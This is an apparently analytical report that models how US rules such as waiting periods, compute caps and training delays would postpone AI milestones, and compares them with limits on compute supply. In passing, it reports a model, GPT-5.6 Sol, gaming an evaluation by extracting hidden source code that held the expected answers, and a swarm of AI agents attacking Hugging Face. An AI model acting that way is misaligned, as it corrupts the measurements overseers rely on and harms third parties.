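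That figure is too low if the cap also slows the search for algorithms. It probably would, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments and weaker AI models to help them. If algorithms improved only twofold a year under the cap, a milestone that had been one year away would arrive 14 months late, and one that had been two years away would arrive 17 months late. The longer the cap lasts, the more AI assistance the company loses compared with one that has no cap.

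As long as total compute keeps growing on schedule, however, the delay can't exceed 1.6 years in a model of this kind. By 1.6 years after the cap, the company has as much research compute as it had just before the cap, and its algorithms and models are better. From then on, it must progress at least as fast as an uncapped company would have from the date of the cap.

The delay can be longer if the feedback also affects total compute. A company with weaker models may earn less, attract less investment and therefore buy fewer chips. If growth in compute fell from 2.5-fold to 2-fold a year, a level of research compute that was two years away would arrive 2.7 years late instead of 1.6. Timeline models that fix compute growth in advance, such as Gan's and ronbodkin's, leave out this effect.

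Gan's equation shows how the different influences combine. Because Gan assumes faster growth in compute, a 4.3-fold cut sets research compute back by 12.6 months and delays TED-AI by about nine months. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan calculates that a smaller cut, halving the capabilities share at AC, delays TED-AI by 4.1 months, compared with 7.5 months if compute weren't growing. Growth shortens the delay because the capped company reaches each later level of capability at a later date, when it has more compute, and so passes through that level faster.

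Larsen and Dean's own simulation of a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 gives a delay of about a year.

### Rules that don't bind

A rule has no effect on a company that would comply with it anyway. A 70 percent cap on capabilities research wouldn't affect a company that devotes 64 percent to it. A model should compare the cap with the share the company would have chosen at the time without the rule, which may differ from today's share. If growing customer demand would have reduced that share to 40 percent, a 15 percent cap would be a 2.7-fold cut, and the setback would be 1.1 years instead of 1.6.

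Rules based on training compute can miss important models when the threshold is too high. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, while the US AI Diffusion Framework used 10²⁶. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected that ten models would exceed 10²⁶ by 2026. But in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A modeller who applied a rule with that threshold to every frontier model would overestimate the delay it causes.

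Better algorithms make the problem worse. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a company can train an equally capable model two years later with a ninth of the compute. A fixed compute threshold that once covered the most capable models will eventually exclude new models that are just as capable.

Limits on experiments can also be too loose to have much effect. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or under a cap of eight H100 chips. A quarter needed hardly any operations because they were more efficient ways of doing the same calculation.

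This evidence applies more to limits on individual experiments than to a cap on a company's total research compute. Eight chips might be enough to develop one innovation but not to test hundreds of ideas at once, and published papers usually leave out failed experiments. Barnett's sample also doesn't include the private methods of the leading US companies. The compute used in the experiments was growing 2.5-fold a year, so a limit that would have slowed research only a little in the past might slow it more by 2028.

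Definitions can have the same effect as a high threshold. Amodei's proposed waiting period covers models with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones. Lifland simulated the proposal with the wait applied to every small improvement, and called that assumption generous. If a company could put a series of slightly better models to work without waiting, the real delay would be shorter.

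### How companies' responses change the delay

Companies can prepare for a rule between its announcement and its start date. For example, the AI Futures Project warns that companies facing a pause might generate training data in advance and use it later. A modeller should therefore raise research inputs before the start date and lower them afterwards. The gain from extra research alone may be small. If Larsen and Dean's example company moved all its customer compute into capabilities research for six months, research would be 14 percent faster under Gan's equation, adding less than a month of progress. Stockpiled data could matter more, because the company could still use it after the rule took effect.

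A company might also move compute abroad if the law covers only data centres in the United States, rather than all the compute the company uses. Suppose it moves 10 percent of its compute abroad and uses all of that for capabilities research. It can still use 15 percent of the remaining 90 percent for the same purpose, so capabilities research gets 23.5 percent of its total compute. The 4.3-fold cut becomes a 2.7-fold cut, and the setback falls from 1.6 years to 1.1.

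Gan notes that a company under a percentage cap could also buy more chips. With a 15 percent cap, the example company would need 4.3 times as much total compute to restore its old research budget. Few companies could do that quickly, but revenue from serving more customers would pay for some of it. An absolute cap would not allow this response.

Chips that companies don't use for research during a restriction can speed up progress afterwards. Gan points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) that a company's installed compute keeps growing during a pause, so the company reaches each later capability level with more compute. A complete 12-month pause starting at AC delays the next small improvement by 12 months, but Gan's equation implies that it delays TED-AI by only about five months.

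The same happens when Congress repeals a cap. The table applies Gan's equation to a cut from 64 to 15 percent that starts at AC.

| Months from AC to the milestone at full speed | Delay with a permanent cap | Delay with a cap repealed after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.7 months | 4.7 months |
| 12 | 7.4 months | 4.0 months |
| 18 | 9.1 months | 2.9 months |
| 36 | 11.4 months | 1.1 months |

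When the temporary cap ends, the company is about five months behind. It then raises its research compute 4.3-fold overnight and makes up much of the loss. A forecaster who assumes that rules last only a few years would therefore overstate the delay by applying the permanent-cap estimate to every future in which Congress adopts a cap.

Such a fast recovery is possible only if the company kept buying chips under the cap. Gan notes that one frontier company buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, so a short restriction might barely affect the supply of compute. Under a long restriction, lower expected returns could reduce investment, leaving less spare compute when the rule ended.

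Finally, safety research can improve capabilities. For example, better methods for making a model follow instructions may also make it more useful. Larsen and Dean would count any research that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that a precise definition is difficult.

The choice can change the setback by months. For a company starting at 64 percent, the 5 percent limit that the AI Futures Project simulated would be a 12.8-fold cut, setting the company back 2.8 years at 2.5-fold annual growth. Adding the project's allowance of another 5 percent for the side effects of safety research reduces the cut to 6.4-fold and the setback to 2.0 years. Nobody has measured these side effects well, so a modeller should give them a range of values.

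## How much delay models assign to binding US rules

Published simulations of proposed US rules give delays of a few days to about a year. The main estimates appeared in November and December 2026.

| Rule | Milestone | Delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days from January 2027 | SAR | About 2 months | Lifland |
| Waiting period of 60–90 days from January 2027 | TED-AI | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
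| Waiting period of 14 days throughout takeoff | SAR | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| Waiting period of 14 days throughout takeoff | TED-AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| Waiting period of 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
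| Compute cap of 15% from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best human experts, so it comes after Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The intelligence explosion is the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. A longer waiting period adds more delay, which is one reason Gould and Bostock's delays are longer than Lifland's.

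### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's own steps

Most of these estimates respond to two essays by Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work before AI reached critical levels of capability.

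The second essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined federal legislation with five elements:

- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
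- A waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, would keep a significantly more capable model out of capabilities research. An agency could lengthen it substantially.
- The government would pace the frontier of AI development.

Forecasters have focused on the waiting period, which is easy to simulate because it has a stated length. Government power to block training could cause a much longer delay, or none, depending on how often officials used it. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over individual decisions, because the science of risk assessment is still weak.

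Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If Congress followed that advice, a state could impose a stricter limit, and a model that included only the federal rule would then underestimate the delay.

Anthropic has taken several steps without waiting for a law. It will keep each model that advances the frontier out of capabilities research for 14 days after training, as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz, the delay was mainly meant to give the company time to secure the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. Anthropic has also paused some model launches and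 given outside evaluators employee-like access.

A forecast about federal rules should include these commitments in its baseline. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout takeoff, a federal 60-day wait would add only 46 days to it. Taking 3.5 months as Lifland's estimate for a 60-day wait and subtracting four weeks, the federal rule would delay TED-AI at Anthropic by about two and a half more months.

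### Why a waiting period delays AI by more than its own length

In Gould and Bostock's simulation, a 60-day wait for every new model causes a 126-day delay because the losses accumulate, even though researchers can keep using a slightly older model during each wait.

A simple approximation shows how. Let L be the length of the wait and M the factor by which better AI multiplies the speed of research between the start of the rule and the milestone. At any moment, using an older model slows research by roughly L times the rate at which research speed is growing. Adding up those losses gives

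delay ≈ L × ln M

This assumes a short wait and constant compute. The delay is 2.3 times the length of the wait if AI makes research ten times as fast by the time of the milestone, and 0.7 times if AI only doubles the speed. Under the formula, the same wait delays TED-AI more than it delays a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) because AI has sped up research more by the later milestone.

The published results for a 14-day wait are consistent with this. Lifland's two-week delay to SAR corresponds to a 2.7-fold increase in research speed, and the four-week delay to TED-AI corresponds to a 7.4-fold increase. Gould and Bostock's 37-day delay to superintelligence corresponds to a 14-fold increase. These factors are rough because compute would grow during the same period.

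The approximation becomes less accurate for longer waits. A long wait slows the frontier, which narrows the gap between the newest model and the one researchers may use. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting adds 2.6 days of delay for a 14-day wait but 2.1 days for a 60-day wait. Growth in compute also shortens the delay. With Gan's equation from the previous section, a 60-day wait that begins at the Automated Coder (AC) milestone delays TED-AI by about 80 days, while the approximation gives 138.

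In the second essay, Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction under control. But Gould and Bostock point out that the simulated four-month delay is well short of the extra year or two he hoped for in September.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) estimates the effect of the 14-day wait without a simulation. If dangerous superintelligence is six model generations away and all progress stops during each wait, the total delay is 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström chose assumptions favourable to Anthropic and still considered the result hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half as long because research continues during the wait in their simulation. For a 60-day wait, Häggström's method would give a delay of 360 days, compared with 126 in the simulation.

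The delay would shrink if a company could avoid the wait by advancing in small steps. In annawang's version, the wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. It would cover a family of models once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so small improvements would add up until they triggered the rule.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that the public should have access to a model for at least 90 days before its developer may use it to build a successor. Time spent preparing a release would add to this delay, so a company that took 60 days to release a finished model would wait 150 days in total. Under Patel's proposal, release controls would also limit research, because a company could not develop its next model using one that officials had kept off the market. A pause in launches,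 such as Anthropic's, would have the same effect.

### Why delaying a training run costs so little

In Lifland's simulation, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, even though it is three times as long as Anthropic's 14-day wait. Lifland thinks the actual postponement is slightly longer.

The training delay happens once, while the wait applies to every new frontier model. If the postponed model would have made research 6 percent faster, six weeks without its help cost the company

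42 days × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days

The company may recover some of this later, because effective compute grows by about 26 percent in six weeks at the rate used in the previous section. annawang therefore prefers to delay a model's use while letting developers keep training it, and also worries that blocking training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

The same delay would set research back more if it came later in takeoff. If the postponed model would have made research 50 percent faster, going without it for six weeks would set research back by about 21 days, before any catch-up.

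According to Lotz, Amodei described the six-week delay as "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a company that started its next model six weeks late could lose half of a three-month lead without much change to the date when any US company first reaches a dangerous capability. That date would not change at all if a competitor was going to get there first.

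The two-to-three-day estimate also doesn't measure how much safety work Anthropic can do. Its security staff get six more weeks to protect the model's weights before the model exists, even if the company later makes up most of the lost research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* is more pessimistic about early pauses. It argues that lifting a pause before the most critical period begins may give developers no extra time during that period, and might even leave them with less. It favors limits that regulators can tighten or relax as they learn more, such as a cap that rises over time.

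### Compute caps and limits on older models

Larsen and Dean's estimate of about a year is the longest delay in the table and one of the least precise. They call it rough, and they published the proposal quickly without being very confident in any particular detail. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

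Gan's equation gives a similar result. Cutting the share of compute used for capabilities research from 64 to 15 percent at AC delays TED-AI by about nine months. The delay depends on the exponent ε, which Gan sets to 0.5. If the time from AC to TED-AI without the cap stays at 18 months, an exponent of 0.25 gives a delay of 5.7 months and an exponent of 0.8 gives 11.1 months. Whether Larsen and Dean's result is right therefore depends on how much companies could achieve with fewer experiments.

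In August, the AI Futures Project compared its minimum compute shares of 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research with its nine-month age limit on models used for AI research. The age limit led to faster progress at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones.

Gan's equation reproduces this pattern. The calculation below assumes that each rule takes effect at AC and that the company was using 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research. For the minimum shares, it counts 10 percent of compute as capabilities research, including the side effects of safety research. "Halfway" means the point at which AI makes research 3.2 times as fast as it did at AC.

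| Rule | AC to halfway | Halfway to TED-AI | Total | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1 months | 2.9 months | 18.0 months | – |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 26.1 months | 3.8 months | 29.9 months | 11.9 months |
| Nine-month age limit | 19.6 months | 6.0 months | 25.6 months | 7.6 months |

The minimum shares cause a longer total delay, but nearly all of it comes before the halfway point. The age limit doubles the length of the second half, when models are improving so fast that a nine-month-old one is far behind. The AI Futures Project would rather gain time late in the intelligence explosion, when the risks are greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. A forecaster who reported only the delay to TED-AI would miss this advantage of the age limit.

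Early delay also has some value because it gives a company more time to improve its security before it has a model that rivals badly want to steal. elifland and romeo think compute caps are about as good as waiting periods or freezes, or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. They consider the difference small enough that political feasibility should decide between them.

In a separate economic model, Gan finds that taking compute from capabilities research to fund safety research delays new capabilities, but taking it from customers does not change when they arrive. A law that only required more safety research might therefore cause little delay, because a company could serve fewer customers instead of cutting capabilities research. The AI Futures Project's 70 percent minimum for customers rules out that response.

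A rule that causes no delay can still reduce risk. In Gan's model, if full-speed development would carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, funding safety research entirely at customers' expense lowers that chance to 51 percent.

### Results from different assumptions about AI research

These estimates are not fully independent, because all of them are connected to the AI Futures Project. Gould and Bostock ran the project's model, and Gan took the 18-month takeoff from it. Lifland published results through the project, as did Larsen and Dean. If the project's model exaggerates how much AI speeds up research, all of these estimates will probably overstate the effect of a waiting period.

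ronbodkin shows how much one assumption can matter. This variant of the AI Futures Model divides the judgment needed for research into two skills. One is choosing small experiments whose results will hold at full scale. The other, called validity, is recognising whether a better score reflects something useful in the real world. Researchers can check the first skill quickly by running the larger experiment, while the second is harder to measure and so harder to train.

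ronbodkin assumes that, at the 2025 pace of progress, AI improves by 3 standard deviations a year at the first skill but by only 0.5 at validity. Without any restrictions, TED-AI then arrives in February 2029. If validity also improves by 3 standard deviations a year, it arrives in June 2027. This 20-month difference is longer than any delay in the table of published estimates, so uncertainty about a single skill affects the arrival date more than the choice between these rules.

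A waiting period also has less effect under ronbodkin's slower assumption. At the 2025 pace, validity then improves by 0.08 standard deviations in 60 days, compared with 0.49 under the faster assumption, so researchers who had to use an older model would lose very little of this skill.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, doubts that an intelligence explosion is near. Many software teams now have AI write almost all their code, yet they deliver software only moderately faster and still need engineers. Narayanan expects something similar in AI research, where people will remain essential for the work that connects one task to the next. If AI eventually only doubled the speed of research, the milestone would be further away, and a 60-day wait would delay it by about 42 days under the approximation above.

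Tadepalli's analysis is less favourable to waiting periods than to compute caps. METR attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli argues that a company will also give its researchers more compute as they become more productive. After accounting for that extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. If so, a cap on research compute would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests, and a waiting period before new models can be used would slow it less.

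*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models algorithmic progress as dependent on the compute used for experiments, and not on AI assistance. A waiting period would cause no delay in such a model.

### Start dates, compliance and uncertainty

Both Lifland's 60–90-day wait and Larsen and Dean's compute cap start in January 2027. Congress is unlikely to meet that date, since new members take office only that month. ronbodkin gives the AI Futures Project's median date for TED-AI as July 2027. If TED-AI arrived then, a law that took effect in 2028 would not delay it, however strict.

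Starting late reduces the delay even if the law arrives before the milestone. In Gan's equation, the cut from 64 to 15 percent has these effects:

| Cap takes effect | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|
| At AC | 9.1 months |
| 9 months after AC | 6.2 months |
| 15 months after AC | 2.7 months |

The simulations also generally assume that companies comply. Larsen and Dean argue in the full version of their proposal that basic auditing would not be reliable enough once companies had a strong incentive to cheat. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If a company under a 15 percent cap secretly used another 6 percent of its total compute for capabilities research, the delay in Gan's equation would fall from 9.1 months to 6.8.

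Waiting periods have the same problem. Lifland argues that almost any limit on research inputs requires auditors to know how a company uses its compute, because otherwise the company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. A developer that secretly ran its newest model on a small part of its compute might avoid much of the delay. Amodei's embedded evaluators could make this harder, and the September essay calls them the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down.

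Lifland stresses that the published delays are medians from wide distributions. Uncertainty about a rule's effect is also linked to uncertainty about when the milestone will arrive. For example, the AI Futures Project notes that its age limit has larger effects when takeoff is fast.

Adding the median delay to every simulated date would hide this relationship, so a modeller should calculate the delay separately for each simulated history. The median of those delays can differ from the gap between the median arrival dates with and without the rules.

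### Evidence from rules already in force

All the delays in these tables come from models of proposed rules or voluntary commitments. Estimating the effect of an existing law is different because it requires evidence about what companies would have done without it.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and Larsen and Dean propose using those frameworks to disclose how companies allocate compute. As with other disclosure duties, a forecaster should model SB 53 as only a small loss of staff time, unless there is evidence that a company delayed training or internal use to comply.

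Laws that apply above a compute threshold may also miss the ways companies now improve their models. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier AI laws in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere largely assumed that larger pretraining runs would produce more advanced AI. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Caputo doesn't measure how much these laws slow AI, but the argument is a reason not to infer a large delay from a law's stated ambitions.

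Release dates can be misleading evidence of delays in AI capability. If a company offered a new model in Europe two months after the United States, the EU's AI Act might have delayed European customers' access, but the company could have been using the model in its own research the whole time. To detect a delay in capability, analysts would need to know when the company finished training the model and when its researchers began to use it. They can't learn either date from the public launch, but embedded evaluators could record both.

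Comparing progress before and after a law took effect would not be enough either. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate in 2026, when SB 53 already applied. The law might have slowed the company slightly while AI assistance and additional compute sped it up by much more. Comparing it with companies the law does not cover would help, but the leading US developers all do business in California, and foreign developers have different access to chips.

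## Comparing federal rules with the supply of compute

In one projection from November 2025, slower growth in compute delays an AI milestone by seven years, while the largest published estimates of the delay from federal rules are about a year. If that projection is right, forecasters should spend more time studying chip supply, power generation and investment than legislation in Congress.

### Why compute might set the pace

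In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) argues that without more chips and data for experiments, adding AI researchers would soon stop helping. Many of the most important algorithms also seem to work only at large scale, so a company short of compute could not discover or benefit from them. Erdil gave about a 10 percent chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

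On this view, the date of a milestone depends on how much capital goes into AI. Erdil extrapolated chip designer Nvidia's revenue to about $20 trillion a year, a rough estimate of what the world pays people for work they could do remotely. At a constant growth rate, revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years. Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, and estimated that fully automating remote work would take about 20 years. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

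Demand doesn't currently seem to be the constraint. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out in 2023, and that demand for AI output still appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

But turning money into working chips takes time. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how the lead time between planning a new AI model and deploying it grows with the size of the investment.

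| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

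Because returns are uncertain, investors are likely to see what one stage earns before paying for the next. Longer lead times lengthen every stage. In mid-2025, OpenAI's compute was worth over $15 billion and was growing 2.2-fold a year, a pace that would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. When Epoch AI accounted for longer lead times, it moved that date to around 2035.

The estimate of the extra lead time for each tenfold increase in compute is loose. It is about a year in one place and eight months in another, with four months also described as plausible. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas one to two years is typical. A company could also keep its training runs growing for a year or two by giving them a larger share of its chips.

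### How fast supply is growing

Growth figures for compute vary widely because they measure different things. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. They also find signs of a further slowdown, but these aren't statistically significant. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

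Compute spending at the leading companies is growing faster than chip sales. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Lead times have not yet visibly slowed these companies' spending.

A model of the leading company should use that company's research compute as an input, not world chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. A company's computing power can grow faster than the world's only if its share of the chips rises, which can't continue indefinitely. A forecast for the 2030s should therefore lower the company's growth rate towards the world's.

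Newer chips can increase the capacity to run AI agents faster than they increase raw computing power. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that this capacity grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A modeller who enters only the 2.6-fold figure will underestimate how much AI labour a company can use.

### From compute to the length of tasks

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimate how a compute slowdown would change forecast dates. They forecast METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. The time horizon at 50 percent success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's total compute for research and training also grew at a steady exponential rate.

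Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. E is the compute used for experiments. The second equation resembles the one for software efficiency in the AI Futures Model, and β again measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas. But experiment compute replaces research effort, so neither human nor AI labour appears, and λ measures how strongly progress responds to experiment compute.

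Dividing the second equation by A gives algorithms a growth rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If E^λ grows faster than A^β, algorithmic progress speeds up, and if it grows more slowly, progress slows down. The rate settles when the two grow equally fast, which means

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

At recent growth rates, half of this adjustment takes only months. Now let γ be the percentage rise in the time horizon from a 1 percent rise in effective compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, both grow at the same rate g, and

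growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g

Since Y and research compute both grew at constant rates in the data, γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues use about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ ÷ β, so the time horizon grows nearly as fast as compute.

Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent rather than 50 percent.

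To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. If γ is constant, the time horizon should rise with compute in a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95 percent after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its training compute.

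Two families are a small sample, and most of the time horizons were indirect estimates from other benchmarks. The line also flattens somewhat for the largest models. That would make a compute slowdown delay progress more, because each further gain would need more compute than the last. When the researchers allowed for diminishing returns, the delay to one-week tasks at 50 percent success rose from two years to seven.

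The main projection uses OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030 and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–30 rate. In this projection, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028, then slows. AI systems reach a 50 percent success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80 percent success rate seven years later than the trend implies.

The delay is longer for the higher success rate because AI reaches it later, so more of the progress takes place after compute growth has slowed. For example, if growth fell to a third of its old rate in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would slip by two years and one due in 2031 would slip by six.

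### Checking the projection against 2026

The projected slowdown hasn't started, so evidence from 2026 can't show whether its dates are right. But the model also implies that growth in the time horizon shouldn't speed up unless growth in compute does, and 2026 provides some evidence about that.

At the start of 2026, the best model could do tasks that take people about five hours with 50 percent success, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) noted in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. If that figure doubled every seven months, it would reach a working month of 167 hours in spring 2028, earlier than the 2029 date implied by the trend. But the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which puts the milestone anywhere from late 2026 to the end of 2028.

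Later measurements of the time horizon are even less reliable. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

Other measures also point to an acceleration. The Epoch Capabilities Index stood at 161 in August, and Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. At the August rate of 15 points a year, that rise would have taken about ten months. They caution that Fable's score is a single data point. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly its base models predict text, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding four years. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training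 with OpenAI's* notes that measures of what the finished models can do haven't accelerated nearly as much.

World chip sales didn't speed up to match, which counts against the strict proportional model. The evidence isn't decisive, because companies can also speed up progress by changing how they use the compute they already have. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, when companies also began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer. A shift like that could cause a temporary burst of progress.

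A larger problem for comparing compute with policy is that the model rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI improves algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Because the equations don't include labour, a million automated researchers would add nothing to progress in the model. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecasts hold only until such an acceleration begins. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, before the projected compute slowdown starts, and if they are right, the seven-year delay will not happen.

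### The case for algorithms

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. The evidence is that most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with under 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Some Claude models therefore advanced the frontier with less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute.

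*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that Anthropic's figure of under 10²⁶ FLOPs for most of its 2026 Claude models includes reinforcement learning after pretraining. A commenter there suggests that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish expects that progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI takes over more research on algorithms.

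These facts are a strong argument against forecasting from the size of training runs alone. They are less relevant to research compute, which Kaplan still calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In one version of their model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes a tenth of a company's research compute and experiments take most of the rest. A company could run a huge number of experiments to discover better algorithms and then need only a modest final training run. Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to additional research compute, which fits this account.

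Kaplan and Whitfill could both be right about the past and still disagree about what would happen if research compute stopped growing. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress would gradually slow towards a halt, whereas in the AI Futures Model, better AI could keep it going, at least for a time. Past data can't show which model is right, because research compute and AI assistance have been rising together. The past rate of progress is also uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold.

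Erdil's point about algorithms that work only at large scale also affects how to interpret that rate. If a new method helps a little in small runs and a lot in large ones, some of what looks like algorithmic progress is due to growth in compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months and compute doesn't grow enough in that time to distort the result much. Davidson wants the companies to publish the data needed to check this.

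### Federal decisions about supply

Compute is hard to separate from policy because federal decisions affect how much compute companies can get. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States. Most new data centres therefore need American land, electricity and permits.

Permitting can take longer than construction. Federal environmental reviews took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, while US chip factories took about 2.5 years to build. Epoch AI expected reviews to be less of an obstacle to new factories in the political climate of 2025, so its supply forecast includes an assumption about policy. It also thought that a determined government could shorten lead times by spending heavily at the start.

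Tariffs and subsidies change how many chips a given budget buys. If a 25 percent tariff raised the price of every chip by 25 percent and a company couldn't increase its budget, it would get 20 percent fewer chips. At 2.5-fold annual growth, that would set its purchases back by about three months (ln 1.25 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.24 years). A subsidy of similar size would bring them forward by about as much. Either could move a milestone further than a short waiting period would.

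The five policy scenarios above cover only rules on developers, so a modeller should add a separate input for export controls and federal decisions about supply, such as permits and tariffs. The "compute" input then covers only what the federal government doesn't decide, such as investors' confidence and the pace of factory construction in Taiwan. A modeller who leaves permits and tariffs under "compute" and reports that compute matters more than policy has attributed some of policy's influence to the market.

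### Comparing the inputs fairly

The seven-year figure doesn't show that compute matters more than a waiting period, because the two estimates come from models with opposite assumptions about AI labour. Whitfill and colleagues' model makes compute growth as important as it can be. The AI Futures Model gives AI assistance much more influence, which increases the effect of a waiting period. A fair comparison has to run both changes through the same model:

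1. Calculate the milestone's median date with every input at its central value and no new rule.
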